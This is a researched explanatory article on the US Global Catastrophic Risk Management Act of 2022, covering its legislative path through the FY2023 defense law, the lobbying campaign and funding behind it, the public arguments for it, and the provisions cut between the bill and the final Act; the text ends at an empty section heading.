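# The campaign for the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

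## How the bill became part of the 2023 defense law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is a US federal law that requires the government to assess the risk of events that could set back human civilization or end the human species, and to plan for feeding, sheltering and protecting the population through a catastrophe. President Joe Biden signed it on 23 December 2022 as sections 7301 to 7309 of the defense law for fiscal year 2023 (Public Law 117-263). It is unusual among US disaster statutes because it defines existential risk and requires an official estimate of it within a year and every ten years after that.

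The act's two main terms differ by severity. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events bad enough to "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is narrower and means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A war that wrecked every large economy but left a billion survivors would meet only the first definition. The drafters' examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, collisions with asteroids or comets, and intended or accidental dangers from emerging technologies.

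The duty falls on the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which plans for disasters and responds to them. The bill's sponsors also cared a good deal about continuity planning, which means planning to keep the government running through a disaster. It includes continuity of operations, which covers the work of individual agencies, and continuity of government, which covers the country's leadership and the government's essential functions.

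Congress passes few bills on their own, but every year it passes the defense authorization act, which sets US defense policy. On 11 October 2022 James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, reminded colleagues in the Congressional Record (2022) that they were about to enter the 62nd year of passing it. Sponsors of bills on other subjects can therefore use the act to get them into law. After a committee approves such a bill, its sponsors file the text as an amendment to the defense bill. If both parties clear the amendment, the managers of the defense bill add it. The text then becomes law with the rest of the act, and neither chamber has to vote on it separately.

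### The bill in committee

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, introduced S. 4488 on 23 June 2022 with Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. The Senate referred the bill to its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Peters chaired that committee and Portman was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, so both were well placed to advance the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have required the President to set up an interagency committee of senior officials within 90 days and send Congress a risk assessment within a year, followed 180 days later by a report on whether continuity plans would hold up in a global catastrophe.

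Portman was retiring, and his term ended with the 117th Congress in January 2023. A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress expires, so the sponsors had a little over six months to pass theirs, with midterm elections during that time.

Every printed version of the bill is titled the Global Catastrophic Risk "Management" Act. *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, a press release from the Senate committee, instead calls it the "Mitigation" Act, as does *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, the release on the committee's approval. In the first release, Peters said that the threats "may be unlikely" but are "also hard to foresee", and that the country should be ready for them. The release also mentioned the abuse of artificial intelligence as one of the risks.

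Michael McCaul, a Republican from Texas, introduced a House version, H.R. 8574, on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service classed it as identical to S. 4488, according to The Lobby News' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. The House sent it to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Committee on Foreign Affairs, and by the next day it was with a subcommittee on emergency management. ProPublica's *H.R.8574* has no later entries.

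The Senate committee took up S. 4488 on 3 August. Hill Heat's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, Hazard Eligibility and Local Projects Act* (2022) lists it on the agenda with bills on quantum computing and cybersecurity, disaster assistance, human trafficking and government procurement. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute amendment to replace the bill's whole text. The new text incorporated technical drafting help from federal agencies, clarified definitions, added members to the interagency committee, changed the reporting and exercise requirements, and added a clause protecting FEMA's existing authority.

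The committee adopted the substitute and approved the bill by voice vote. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the written report that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee issued in December, lists ten of the fourteen members as present: Peters, Hassan, Sinema, Rosen, Padilla, Ossoff, Lankford, Romney, Scott and Hawley. Portman is not on the list, although the same paragraph credits him with offering the substitute at the meeting. Because a voice vote produces no tally, it is fair to infer that nobody present cared to force a count, but not that all ten were in favor.

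Three days later John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, became cosponsors. The bill then had two sponsors from each party, and the version that the U.S. Senate (2022) printed in December lists all four.

### Into the defense bill

The first attempt to attach the bill to the defense act came on 28 September, when Portman filed Senate amendment 5808. The House had already passed its defense bill, H.R. 7900, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jack Reed and Inhofe, had submitted a replacement text as amendment 5499. Portman's amendment would have added the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to that text as a separate division. The version in the Congressional Record (2022) still included the interagency committee and still gave the work to the President. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which means that it was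 on file and awaiting action.

On 11 October, Reed filed amendment 6464 on behalf of Peters and Portman. It was a package of homeland security and government management bills, numbered from section 5001 to section 5248, with the Act first and Portman's two smaller proposals from September further down. This version, also in the Congressional Record (2022), removes the interagency committee. The Secretary of Homeland Security does the assessment instead, and must consult most of the officials who would have sat on the committee. The largest change to the bill therefore came in the thirteen days between the two filings, and neither filing included an explanation.

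On the same day, Reed put forward a modified version of the Senate's defense text with 75 amendments that both parties had cleared. He told the Senate that these included six major authorization bills from other committees. *Senate Moves Defense Authorization* (2022), by Austin Harrison of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that senators had submitted more than 900 amendments. Any one of them was unlikely to succeed, but a package from a committee's chair and ranking member had a much better chance than a lone amendment from a retiring senator.

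Amendment 6464 may have been among the 75. The Congressional Record's *Amendments Submitted and Proposed* (2022) lists it as one of more than thirty amendments that Reed submitted that day, nearly all for colleagues. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table without a vote. But that evidently did not prevent an amendment from being included, because the Coast Guard's authorization bill was in the same batch and was treated the same way, and negotiators later described a Coast Guard division as part of the Senate's text.

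Senators then left Washington until 14 November. Harrison said committee staff would settle 80 to 90 percent of the differences with the House before the midterms, and the rest would go to the "Big Four", the chairs and ranking members of the two Armed Services Committees. These private negotiations replaced the formal conference committee that would once have reconciled the two chambers' bills.

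The House took up the agreed text on 8 December under a different bill number, H.R. 7776, and a procedure that allowed forty minutes of debate on the whole defense bill, according to the Congressional Record's *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022). The Senate passed the bill on 15 December. The Association of Defense Communities' *Senate Sends NDAA to Biden for Signature* (2022), published the next day, covered the $858 billion total, a military pay raise and the end of the Pentagon's COVID-19 vaccine mandate, but did not mention global catastrophe.

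### What the negotiators left in writing

The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022) is the official account of the compromise. Adam Smith, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, submitted it on 8 December, and the defense law gives it the same standing as a conference committee's explanation. It is more than two hundred pages long, but it covers the Act only in a three-sentence entry shared with most of the homeland security division, and that entry does not name the Act. By contrast, a provision that designates one chemical security center as a DHS laboratory has its own entry.

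Still, there is strong circumstantial evidence that the negotiators worked from the October Peters–Portman package. In the entry, they cited the Senate's homeland security provisions as sections 5001 to 5248, which is exactly the numbering of amendment 6464. Those numbers are unlikely to come from the Senate's main text, because elsewhere in the statement section 5101 of that text is a provision on amphibious ships. In the package, section 5101 is the Act's short title. The package also gives the Act nine sections, as the final law does.

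The entry's last sentence is confusing because it attributes the outcome to "the House provision with modifying amendments", although McCaul's bill had not moved since July. But that phrase covers dozens of unrelated sections at once, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany Division F* (2022) separately explains what that committee and its House counterpart agreed on for the intelligence part of the same law. No equivalent for the homeland security division has come to light. The only public records of the negotiations over the Act are the successive drafts and that one entry.

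### The committee's written case

S. 4488 itself was still advancing slowly, but it never came to a vote. On 9 November Phillip Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), sent Peters a cost estimate. The CBO expected the bill to have no effect on direct spending, which doesn't need an annual vote, and to change revenue by between zero and $500,000 over ten years. These figures left out the bill's main costs, which would have been staff time, studies and a national exercise. Congress appropriates money for such work each year, and the CBO marked that spending "not estimated". The CBO also assessed a version of the bill that included the interagency committee, which the October package had already dropped.

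The committee's report came out on 13 December, five days after the House took up the final defense text. It also describes the interagency committee. The report is a valuable guide to what the sponsors wanted in August, but it cannot be used to explain the law that Biden signed on 23 December.

In a two-paragraph argument for legislating, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reasoned that catastrophic events are hard to foresee and unlikely, but could do so much harm that the government should be better prepared for them. It cited a document by an outside group, the Global Challenges Foundation, and *Global Trends 2040*, a March 2021 report by the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies. The committee took two points from the council: that advances in technology both reduce and create existential risk,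 and that unlikely, high-impact events may be difficult and expensive to prepare for, but working out strategies in advance can provide some resilience.

Citing the council let the committee present human extinction as a subject that US intelligence analysts already took seriously, but it was weak evidence for this particular bill. The committee quoted no probabilities from the council, and nothing it cited was relevant to whether an interagency committee was the right remedy. The remark about expense also raises a question about price that neither the committee nor the CBO answered.

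After the report was filed, S. 4488 went onto the Senate's calendar as number 638, the last action listed in ProPublica's *S.4488*. Neither chamber voted on the standalone bill. LegiScan's *US SB4488* lists it as "died in chamber", which is accurate but badly misleading on its own, because most of its substance had by then become law through another bill.

This account comes entirely from congressional documents, which record dates far more fully than they identify the people involved. The committee's legislative history mentions no hearing, so there is no testimony to show who brought the idea to Portman and Peters. It says agencies helped with the drafting but doesn't name them. The documents also don't show who wanted the interagency committee removed. The White House, DHS, the Armed Services negotiators and the sponsors could each have had reasons to want this, and the only names on the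 October amendment are Reed, Peters and Portman.

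## Who campaigned for the bill and what they argued

The firmest evidence of an organized campaign for the Act comes from lobbying disclosures, which identify a group outside government that pressed for it. Congress's documents do not identify any. US law requires firms that lobby for a client to report each quarter on the issues and bills they worked on. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*, which draws on these reports, shows that lobbyists for this small nonprofit listed both S. 4488 and H.R. 8574.

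### The Action Fund and its lobbyists

The nonprofit was the Action Fund for Technology and Emerging Risk (AFTER) of Silver Spring, Maryland, whose name varies slightly between sources. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt group that can lobby far more freely than a charity. In its 2023 tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, the fund reported finishing a campaign from the previous year called "Project Global Shield". The campaign had urged the US government to "more comprehensively assess and reduce global catastrophic and existential risk", which is a fair summary of the bill.

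ProPublica lists four lobbyists. Andy Keiser had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a Republican representative from Michigan. Natalie Enclade had directed FEMA's work on individual and community preparedness, and had worked at the Senate homeland security committee on loan from the DHS inspector general's office. Ryan Berger had worked for three Republican senators, including as deputy chief of staff to Joni Ernst of Iowa. ProPublica lists no government posts for the fourth, Phil Anderson. Enclade's experience was the most relevant, since it covered both FEMA and the committee that took up the bill. But ProPublica does not date these jobs, so it is unclear how many of the committee's 2022 staff Enclade knew.

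The House bill dates from late July 2022, so the earliest quarterly lobbying report that could have listed it covers July to September. The Senate committee's vote and Portman's first amendment came in the same months. The lobbyists may have started earlier, perhaps even before Portman introduced his Senate bill, but the start date is unknown.

The firm was probably Navigators Global, a Washington lobbying company. The *Josh Finestone* page on LittleSis, a database of links between influential people, lists a Ryan Berger as a principal there, and the U.S. Senate's lobbying register lists Philmore B. Anderson as the firm's contact. Neither record mentions the Action Fund, so the connection is inferred from these two matching names. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* adds some support, since it shows the same firm later lobbying for Global Shield, an advocacy group with almost the same name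 as the campaign.

### Who paid

The Action Fund raised about $200,000 in 2021 and spent almost none of it. In 2022 it raised about $637,000 and spent about $200,000. $626,000 of the 2022 income was a grant from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, while negotiators were still settling the defense bill, and the Action Fund returned the whole grant on 23 October 2023.

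The accounts in Siviq's copy of the return suggest that donors other than FTX ultimately paid for the campaign. The public version of the return omits their names. The fund started 2022 with about $199,100, spent about $199,500 during the year, and still held $636,970 at the end, more than the entire FTX grant. The grant could still have helped, because a group that expects $626,000 can afford to spend its reserves.

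The lobbyists' fees are otherwise unknown, but these figures show that the fund cannot have paid them more than about $200,000 in 2022. In 2023 it spent $38,182 on all outside contractors combined. It gave its last $20,183 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and dissolved that December.

### Jared Brown and the existential-risk groups

Jared Brown, the fund's president, had worked on emergency management and homeland security policy at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. He then joined the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group, as an adviser on government affairs. Seth Baum wrote in *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown* that outreach to the US government was a growing part of the institute's work. Brown held a similar position at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI and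 other powerful technologies.

Brown had become the Future of Life Institute's director of US and international policy by the time of an undated biography from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The biography, *Jared Brown*, also lists him as the Action Fund's president and says his work in both positions includes advocacy with policymakers and advice on draft policy.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* does not show the institute's own lobbyists working on the bill. The eight bills it lists include neither S. 4488 nor H.R. 8574. Most are spending bills or bills on technological competition, and they run from fiscal year 2021 to fiscal year 2024, so dates alone don't explain the omission. The institute's three lobbyists are also different people from the Action Fund's four. The institute shared a senior employee with the campaign, but it is unclear whether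 it was one of the unnamed donors.

GCRI's known contribution before the bill was commentary. GCRI's *The Defense Production Act and the Failure to Prepare for Catastrophic Incidents* summarizes an essay that Brown wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic about the law that lets the President direct private industry in an emergency. Brown called the government's improvised use of the law "Exhibit A" of a failure, under both parties, to adapt it to modern threats. The essay shows that Brown already thought the government was badly prepared for catastrophes, but it is not evidence that GCRI lobbied for S. 4488, and no disclosure suggests that it did.

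### The case that Carson and Rogers made

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, made the fullest public argument for the bill in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. The news site Breaking Defense published the article in August 2022, just after McCaul and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, had introduced the House version. Carson had also been under secretary of the Army, and Rogers, Keiser's former employer, had chaired the House Intelligence Committee.

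They began by citing COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as signs that the government might be underestimating some of the gravest risks. They argued that officials were vaguely aware of such threats but often dismissed them as too unlikely or too strange. To show that the subject was respectable, they quoted the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, including its examples of runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

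Carson and Rogers mainly argued that the government needed to coordinate its work on catastrophic risks. The health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids, the State Department works on arms control and the Pentagon studies emerging technologies, but each has its own priorities, resources and sense of urgency. Carson and Rogers wrote that the government had never assessed these risks together or made a plan to address them all. Under the bill, the government would do this assessment and use it to review its continuity plans, which cover everything from bunkers to emergency communication networks. The two men called these plans the country's "last line of defense". They also argued that a better understanding of the risks would help the Defense Department set priorities. They concluded that Congress should pass the bill that year and that few items on its agenda deserved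 higher priority.

This is a good argument for an assessment. If each agency studies only its own hazards, nobody can compare them or notice that the same preparations would help with several. The argument is much weaker on what would happen after the report was finished. Carson and Rogers complained that agencies had different priorities and resources, but did not explain why a report would change either. They gave no probabilities or costs to support their claim about the bill's priority. They also wrote almost entirely about keeping the government running and left out the bill's plan for meeting civilians' basic needs.

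No source confirms that the article was part of the Action Fund's campaign, though Keiser's old job suggests it might have been. Carson and Rogers mentioned neither Keiser nor the fund, and a former intelligence chairman could easily have become interested in the subject without prompting. Carson later co-founded an advocacy group for AI regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

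### The sponsors' case and the question of misuse

When the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill, Portman also cited COVID-19 as a precedent, saying the pandemic had shown that the country faced deadly risks it was not prepared for. The committee's release listed AI failures, new diseases, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares as further examples. Peters put more weight on recovery and on getting federal help to people in Michigan and elsewhere.

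COVID-19 was a familiar example, but it does not illustrate the need for the bill especially well because, as Carson and Rogers noted, the health department already had a mandate to prepare for even worse pandemics. The government had therefore identified the danger and still coped badly, which suggests that it needed to act on its assessments at least as much as it needed a new one.

The sponsors were less consistent about AI. When Peters announced the bill in June, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee said it would help counter the risk of AI "being abused". The word "abused" appeared again in the release on the committee's approval, alongside a warning about "AI systems gone awry", and Portman spoke of "runaway uses" of technology.

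Readers noticed the difference on the online forums of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize preventing human extinction. One asked whether the senators were thinking only of misuse, where people use AI to do harm, or also of misalignment, where an AI system acts against its makers' intentions. Another pointed to the phrase "gone awry" as evidence that they had misalignment in mind. A third doubted that the senators were imagining anything like the AI takeover scenarios discussed on these forums. Someone replied that other government writing on catastrophic risk often cited the researchers behind such ideas.

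Misuse and unintended harm need different remedies. A government worried only about misuse can concentrate on keeping dangerous systems away from criminals and hostile states. If a system can also cause a catastrophe when nobody intends harm, officials need to look at how responsible companies build and test their products. The Act covers more than misuse, since its examples include both intended and accidental dangers from emerging technologies. But an accident could be an ordinary software failure, and the sponsors never said publicly whether they also meant a system that resists human control.

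### Endorsements and borrowed ideas

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, publicly endorsed the bill. Its *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* gets the bill's name slightly wrong, calling it the "Preparedness" Act, and presents it as a first step toward a national plan. The federation compared the $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House wanted to help prevent the next pandemic. On those figures, the $65 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such loss by about 0.4 percentage points. This is a strong argument for spending money on pandemic prevention, but it is much less relevant to S. 4488, which would have paid for reports, plans and an exercise.

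The federation also used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that a technology can become dangerous much faster than governments expect. Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might lead to powerful bombs. The first bombs followed within a few years, and in little more than a decade there were enough for a handful of leaders to destroy civilization. Its other example was an algorithm that could identify a cure for drug-resistant bacteria but could also help terrorists find viruses that evade treatment.

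This endorsement may not have come before the Act became law. The undated article describes the bill as pending, with lawmakers still working out the details, which suggests 2022. But it says the Justice Department indicted several Russian intelligence officers over attacks on infrastructure "just last year". A grand jury returned those charges in August 2021 and the department announced them in March 2022, so the article could date from either 2022 or 2023. In either case, it is evidence of support for the bill but not of influence over its text.

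In its December report, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited a 2021 survey of catastrophic risks by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization. It cited the survey for a list of dangers that included weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic climate change and ecological collapse, and for the risk of AI "being abused". Peters's office had used almost the same wording in June, so the committee may well have added the citation to language it already had. The committee's staff evidently knew of the foundation's work, but they could have found it without any contact with the foundation, and there is no sign that the foundation lobbied for the bill.

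### Sceptics and the limits of the campaign's influence

No organization seems to have opposed the bill publicly, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee printed no dissenting views with its report. One likely reason is that the bill required nothing of anyone outside the federal government. The committee found that the bill would have no regulatory impact and would impose no costs on state, local or tribal governments. A forum commenter similarly argued in 2022 that voters did not feel strongly about obscure catastrophes and that no powerful company was likely to lobby on the subject.

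The main doubt people expressed was about bureaucracy. Another forum reader asked whether interagency committees had tended to work in the past or had just added bureaucracy. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this objection and replied that the stakes were too high to take chances. That doesn't answer the question, because high stakes make it more important to choose a body that works but aren't evidence that an interagency committee would work. The negotiators dropped the committee in October, though nobody has said publicly whether concern about bureaucracy was the reason.

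The campaign had a clear aim, paid lobbyists with useful experience, and a president who knew both disaster policy and Congress. The lack of opposition may have made this help more valuable, since a bill that nobody opposes and few voters have heard of can easily fail from neglect. The people drafting the bill may also have had informal contact with the effective altruism community. One forum commenter understood that they already knew about the community and could ask for help if they wanted it, and advised readers not to organize a public effort to influence the bill. This account is secondhand, but it could explain why the movement left so few public traces.

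The campaign probably helped the sponsors keep the bill moving, but there is no evidence that it wrote the bill or that the Act would have failed without it. No source connects the Action Fund to a particular sentence of the bill or shows that it brought the idea to Portman and Peters. The lobbyists' filings also named the House version, which made no progress. The chair and ranking member of the relevant committee sponsored the Senate version, and their position probably explains more of the difference than the lobbying does. The bill's public supporters also wanted coordination across the whole government, but the interagency committee that would have provided it was dropped from the bill.

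## What the law requires and what was cut from the bill

The largest of many changes to the bill between June and December 2022 was the removal of the interagency committee. The Act still requires a risk assessment and a plan for looking after civilians, but assigns them to DHS and FEMA instead of the President. It no longer requires anyone to check the government's continuity plans or to publish the results. One of the most damaging changes, the loss of a deadline for the civilian plan, came from the substitute that Portman himself offered in committee in August, rather than from the negotiators of the defense law.

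| | Bill as introduced (June) | Senate committee's substitute (August) | The Act (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | President, with an interagency committee | President, with an interagency committee | DHS Secretary and FEMA Administrator |
| Risk assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
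| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity plans | Yes | Yes, with more contents | No |
| Plan for civilians | Strategy within a year, then an implementation plan | Annex with no deadline | Annex with no deadline |
| Publication | Unclassified assessment, public strategy | Unclassified assessment, public strategy | No rule |
| Definition of "threats" | Mentions extinction | Mentions extinction | Mentions infrastructure failure instead |

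The October package no longer included the interagency committee, the continuity report or the rules on publication. The version in the Congressional Record still has the intelligence review, the 30-year forecast and the reference to extinction, so those were cut in the eight weeks before the House took up the final text.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act's definitions are now in section 821 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk covers only human extinction, while global catastrophic risk is the risk of events or incidents grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The phrase was "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" in the bill and the October package, but the Act omits "destroy". The omission makes little practical difference, since anything that destroyed civilization would also harm it.

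The change to a third definition matters more. The bill defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as threats that could badly harm or destroy civilization "at the global scale, or lead to human extinction". The Act defines them as threats that "with varying likelihood may produce consequences severe enough" to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or "significant harm to human civilization". The new definition adds infrastructure and omits both extinction and the global scale, although the term it defines still contains the word "existential".

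The assessment still covers extinction, because the report to Congress must address existential risk, which the Act defines separately. But the report's sections on individual threats use the looser term. A solar storm that shut down the US power grid for years would seem to qualify, even if most of the world escaped. The looser term brings the law closer to DHS's ordinary work of protecting infrastructure. That may be why the negotiators made the change, though they left no explanation. The drawback is that officials could fill a report with serious but survivable national disasters and pay little attention to the much worse ones that prompted the bill.

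The Act, the June bill and the substitute all give "emerging technologies" as an example, but none of them mentions AI. The sponsors clearly had AI in mind, since the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee mentioned it repeatedly when announcing its vote. The drafters were not avoiding the term, because the October package also contained an "Advancing American AI Act" on the government's own use of AI. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on global risks in the Spanish-speaking world, gave AI and engineered pandemics as its examples of emerging technologies when it summarized the law. That is a natural reading, but DHS could have met its duty while writing very little about AI.

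### What the report must contain

Most of the report's required contents are almost word for word the same as in the June version. Section 823 of the U.S. Code requires the report to give expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. "Cumulative" apparently means the risk from all threats together, because the Act elsewhere contrasts it with the risk from particular threats. If six independent threats each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in 30 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be just under 6 percent. Experts cannot simply combine the figures this way, because real threats are not independent. A nuclear war, for example, could also disrupt the climate and weaken defenses against disease.

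The report must also analyze the most concerning threats one at a time, again separating likelihood from consequences and describing the uncertainties. The separation is useful because a single score could make a very rare event that would kill everyone look the same as a more common one that would kill far fewer people. DHS has to give these individual estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The cumulative estimate has no such exception, which is strange because it has to include any threat that nobody can credibly put a number on. Experts can guess at the total directly, but their guess will be no more reliable than their views on the threats that are hardest to estimate.

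DHS must list all potential catastrophic or existential threats, even very unlikely ones, and explain the risks it analyzes in both technical and lay terms. The Act gives its hazards only as examples, and a list confined to them would hardly be comprehensive. The political scientist Roger Pielke, however, in *Global Existential Risks*, describes AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes as six areas that Congress wanted the assessment to focus on. One of his readers regretted that Congress had left out a massive solar storm, which DHS was free to include.

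The Act also requires a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether and why risk is likely to rise or fall significantly over the next 10 years, down from 30 in the bill. Ten years has some logic, since each forecast would last until the next report, but the estimate of cumulative risk still covers 30 years. To produce that estimate, experts have to assume something about how dangerous new technologies will be in years 11 to 30, and the Act no longer requires a forecast that would set out those assumptions.

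The remaining items are about the assessment itself. DHS must explain what limited its analysis and how more research, resources or legal authority could help, and propose better ways to assess the risks in future. It must also recommend legislation where appropriate, but only to support "evaluation and assessment". DHS may add other matters it considers appropriate, which could include preventive measures, but nothing on the list requires it to propose ways to make a catastrophe less likely. This makes "Mitigation Act", the name in the sponsors' press releases, rather misleading. The June bill had no such requirement either, so the negotiators did not remove it.

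The bill and the October package required consultation with experts on global catastrophic and existential risks, including people from universities, companies and nongovernmental groups. The Act instead requires DHS to consult experts on each of its example hazards and to share what it learns with the other agencies involved. DHS could meet this requirement by consulting volcanologists, nuclear strategists and other specialists who have never studied human extinction. The requirement no longer explicitly covers researchers who study existential risk as a subject in its own right, such as those at the groups close to the campaign.

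### The plan for civilians

The Act's other main requirement is a catastrophic incident annex. Under section 824 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must add one to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together on disasters. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting basic needs, meaning any goods, services or activities "necessary to protect the health, safety, and general welfare of the civilian population". The June bill listed food, water, shelter, basic communications and public safety as basic needs. The substitute added sanitation and health services, and the Act kept them.

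The law makes this plan unusually demanding by requiring DHS to assume that disasters have destroyed or disabled several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water. DHS must also assume that state, local, tribal and territorial governments are equally hard hit or barely working, and that the emergency is more than they can handle under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. Finally, it must assume that the armed forces cannot help much, because they are busy with an armed or cyber conflict or because the catastrophe has disabled them too.

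The strategy must still describe how the federal government would work with states, the National Guard, police and relief charities, although planners must assume that many of these could barely function. That may be why the annex emphasizes self-reliance so heavily. One of its stated aims is "non-reliance on government relief" in periods of high tension or after a disaster. The annex must also cover public alerts, information campaigns, domestic supplies of essential goods and agreements with allied countries.

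The annex is only weakly connected to the risk assessment. In June, the bill defined a "catastrophic incident" as one that damaged several levels of US critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten civilians. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee replaced this with a broader definition, which the Act kept. It covers any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption "in an area", so a bad hurricane could qualify. The planning assumptions describe something far worse, but nothing requires the strategy to use the assessment's findings or to address any particular threat on its list. Planners could finish the annex without working out how people would eat in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and crops would fail.

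The wording about federal action also changed from a commitment to a recommendation. The bill that Portman sent to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in June required a description of actions that the President "will take". By October this had become actions that the federal government "should take".

### What the cuts removed

A senior representative of the President would have co-chaired the interagency committee with FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience, giving the White House a direct role. Under section 822 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator instead coordinate the assessment with senior designees of most of the same officials. This gives FEMA a larger role than it had in the October package, where its Administrator was one of many officials for the Secretary to consult and DHS as a whole would have led the exercise that FEMA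 now leads.

The list of officials no longer includes the Director of National Intelligence or the National Intelligence Council, even though the Senate committee had relied on the council's work to justify the bill. Both were already missing in October. The chair of the Federal Reserve was removed later, and the financial sector was removed from the annex's list of damaged sectors. These two later cuts look connected, perhaps because other congressional committees oversee banking, but nobody has explained them. DHS can still involve anyone it considers appropriate.

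The Act gives the Secretary little power over other departments. Under Section 825, the Secretary gains no new authority except to "coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports, a restriction that was not in the October package. DHS can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Energy for data and staff, but it cannot use the Act to make them cooperate. The bill did not let its interagency committee give orders either, but a President can direct other departments, which a Homeland Security Secretary generally cannot do. The exception does not mention the annex, so DHS can change plans it shares with other agencies only under whatever authority it already had.

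In the continuity report, the President would have judged whether existing plans would hold up and considered whether to revise the executive order and presidential directive behind them. The substitute added a study of gaps in technology and a plan to involve senior leaders more in exercises. The report would also have included the bill's only budget proposal, so cutting the report removed the clearest way to turn a finding about risk into a request for money. It also removed the part of the bill that Carson and Rogers had presented as a check on the country's last line of defense.

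The intelligence review would have examined how well intelligence collection, early warning and detection systems could help evaluate particular threats. Without that review, DHS can tell Congress that a danger is likely but not whether anyone would detect it in advance. DHS could mention gaps in detection when it explains the limits of its analysis, but it doesn't have to.

The bill would have required the assessment and continuity report to be unclassified, each with an optional classified annex, and the strategy to be available to the public. The Act has no such rules. DHS must send the assessment to the Senate's homeland security and armed services committees and the House's transportation and armed services committees, and can decide whether anyone else sees it. Secrecy would do the most harm to the civilian strategy, which expects people to look after themselves and is of little use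 to them if they can't read it.

### Deadlines that depend on each other

The first assessment was due on 23 December 2023, a year after Biden signed the Act, and the next is due by the same date in 2033. The June bill required only one assessment. The substitute added a repeat every ten years, one of the few ways the Act is stronger than the original bill. Ten years is still a long gap for a subject that includes emerging technologies, and Pielke recommends an update every year or two.

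The annex has no deadline. FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of DHS adding the annex, and DHS must send Congress a final report, including a review of the exercise, within a year of the exercise. Each of these deadlines starts only when the previous step is finished, so if DHS took five years over the annex, the exercise could legally wait until the end of the sixth year and the final report until the end of the seventh. If DHS never added the annex, the later deadlines would never start.

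DHS must also recommend ways to improve readiness and fill gaps in preparedness. These recommendations have no deadline either and can go in the final report. The requirements for the exercise, the recommendations and the final report are easy to overlook because the U.S. Code prints them in a note below section 824, but they are as binding as those with their own sections.

The June bill set a deadline for each step. If Biden had signed it on 23 December 2022, the strategy would have been due by December 2023, the implementation plan by March 2024, the exercise by March 2025 and the final report by March 2026. The substitute replaced the strategy with the annex, which had no deadline, and removed the implementation plan. It also removed a requirement that state, local and tribal governments and the owners of critical infrastructure take part in the exercise.

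The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gave no reason for dropping the deadline. The summary in its December report still described an implementation plan that the committee's substitute had removed. There is no evidence that agencies asked for a looser schedule, though they had helped with the drafting and those that would have to do the work had an obvious interest in one.

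### A forecast about the missing committee

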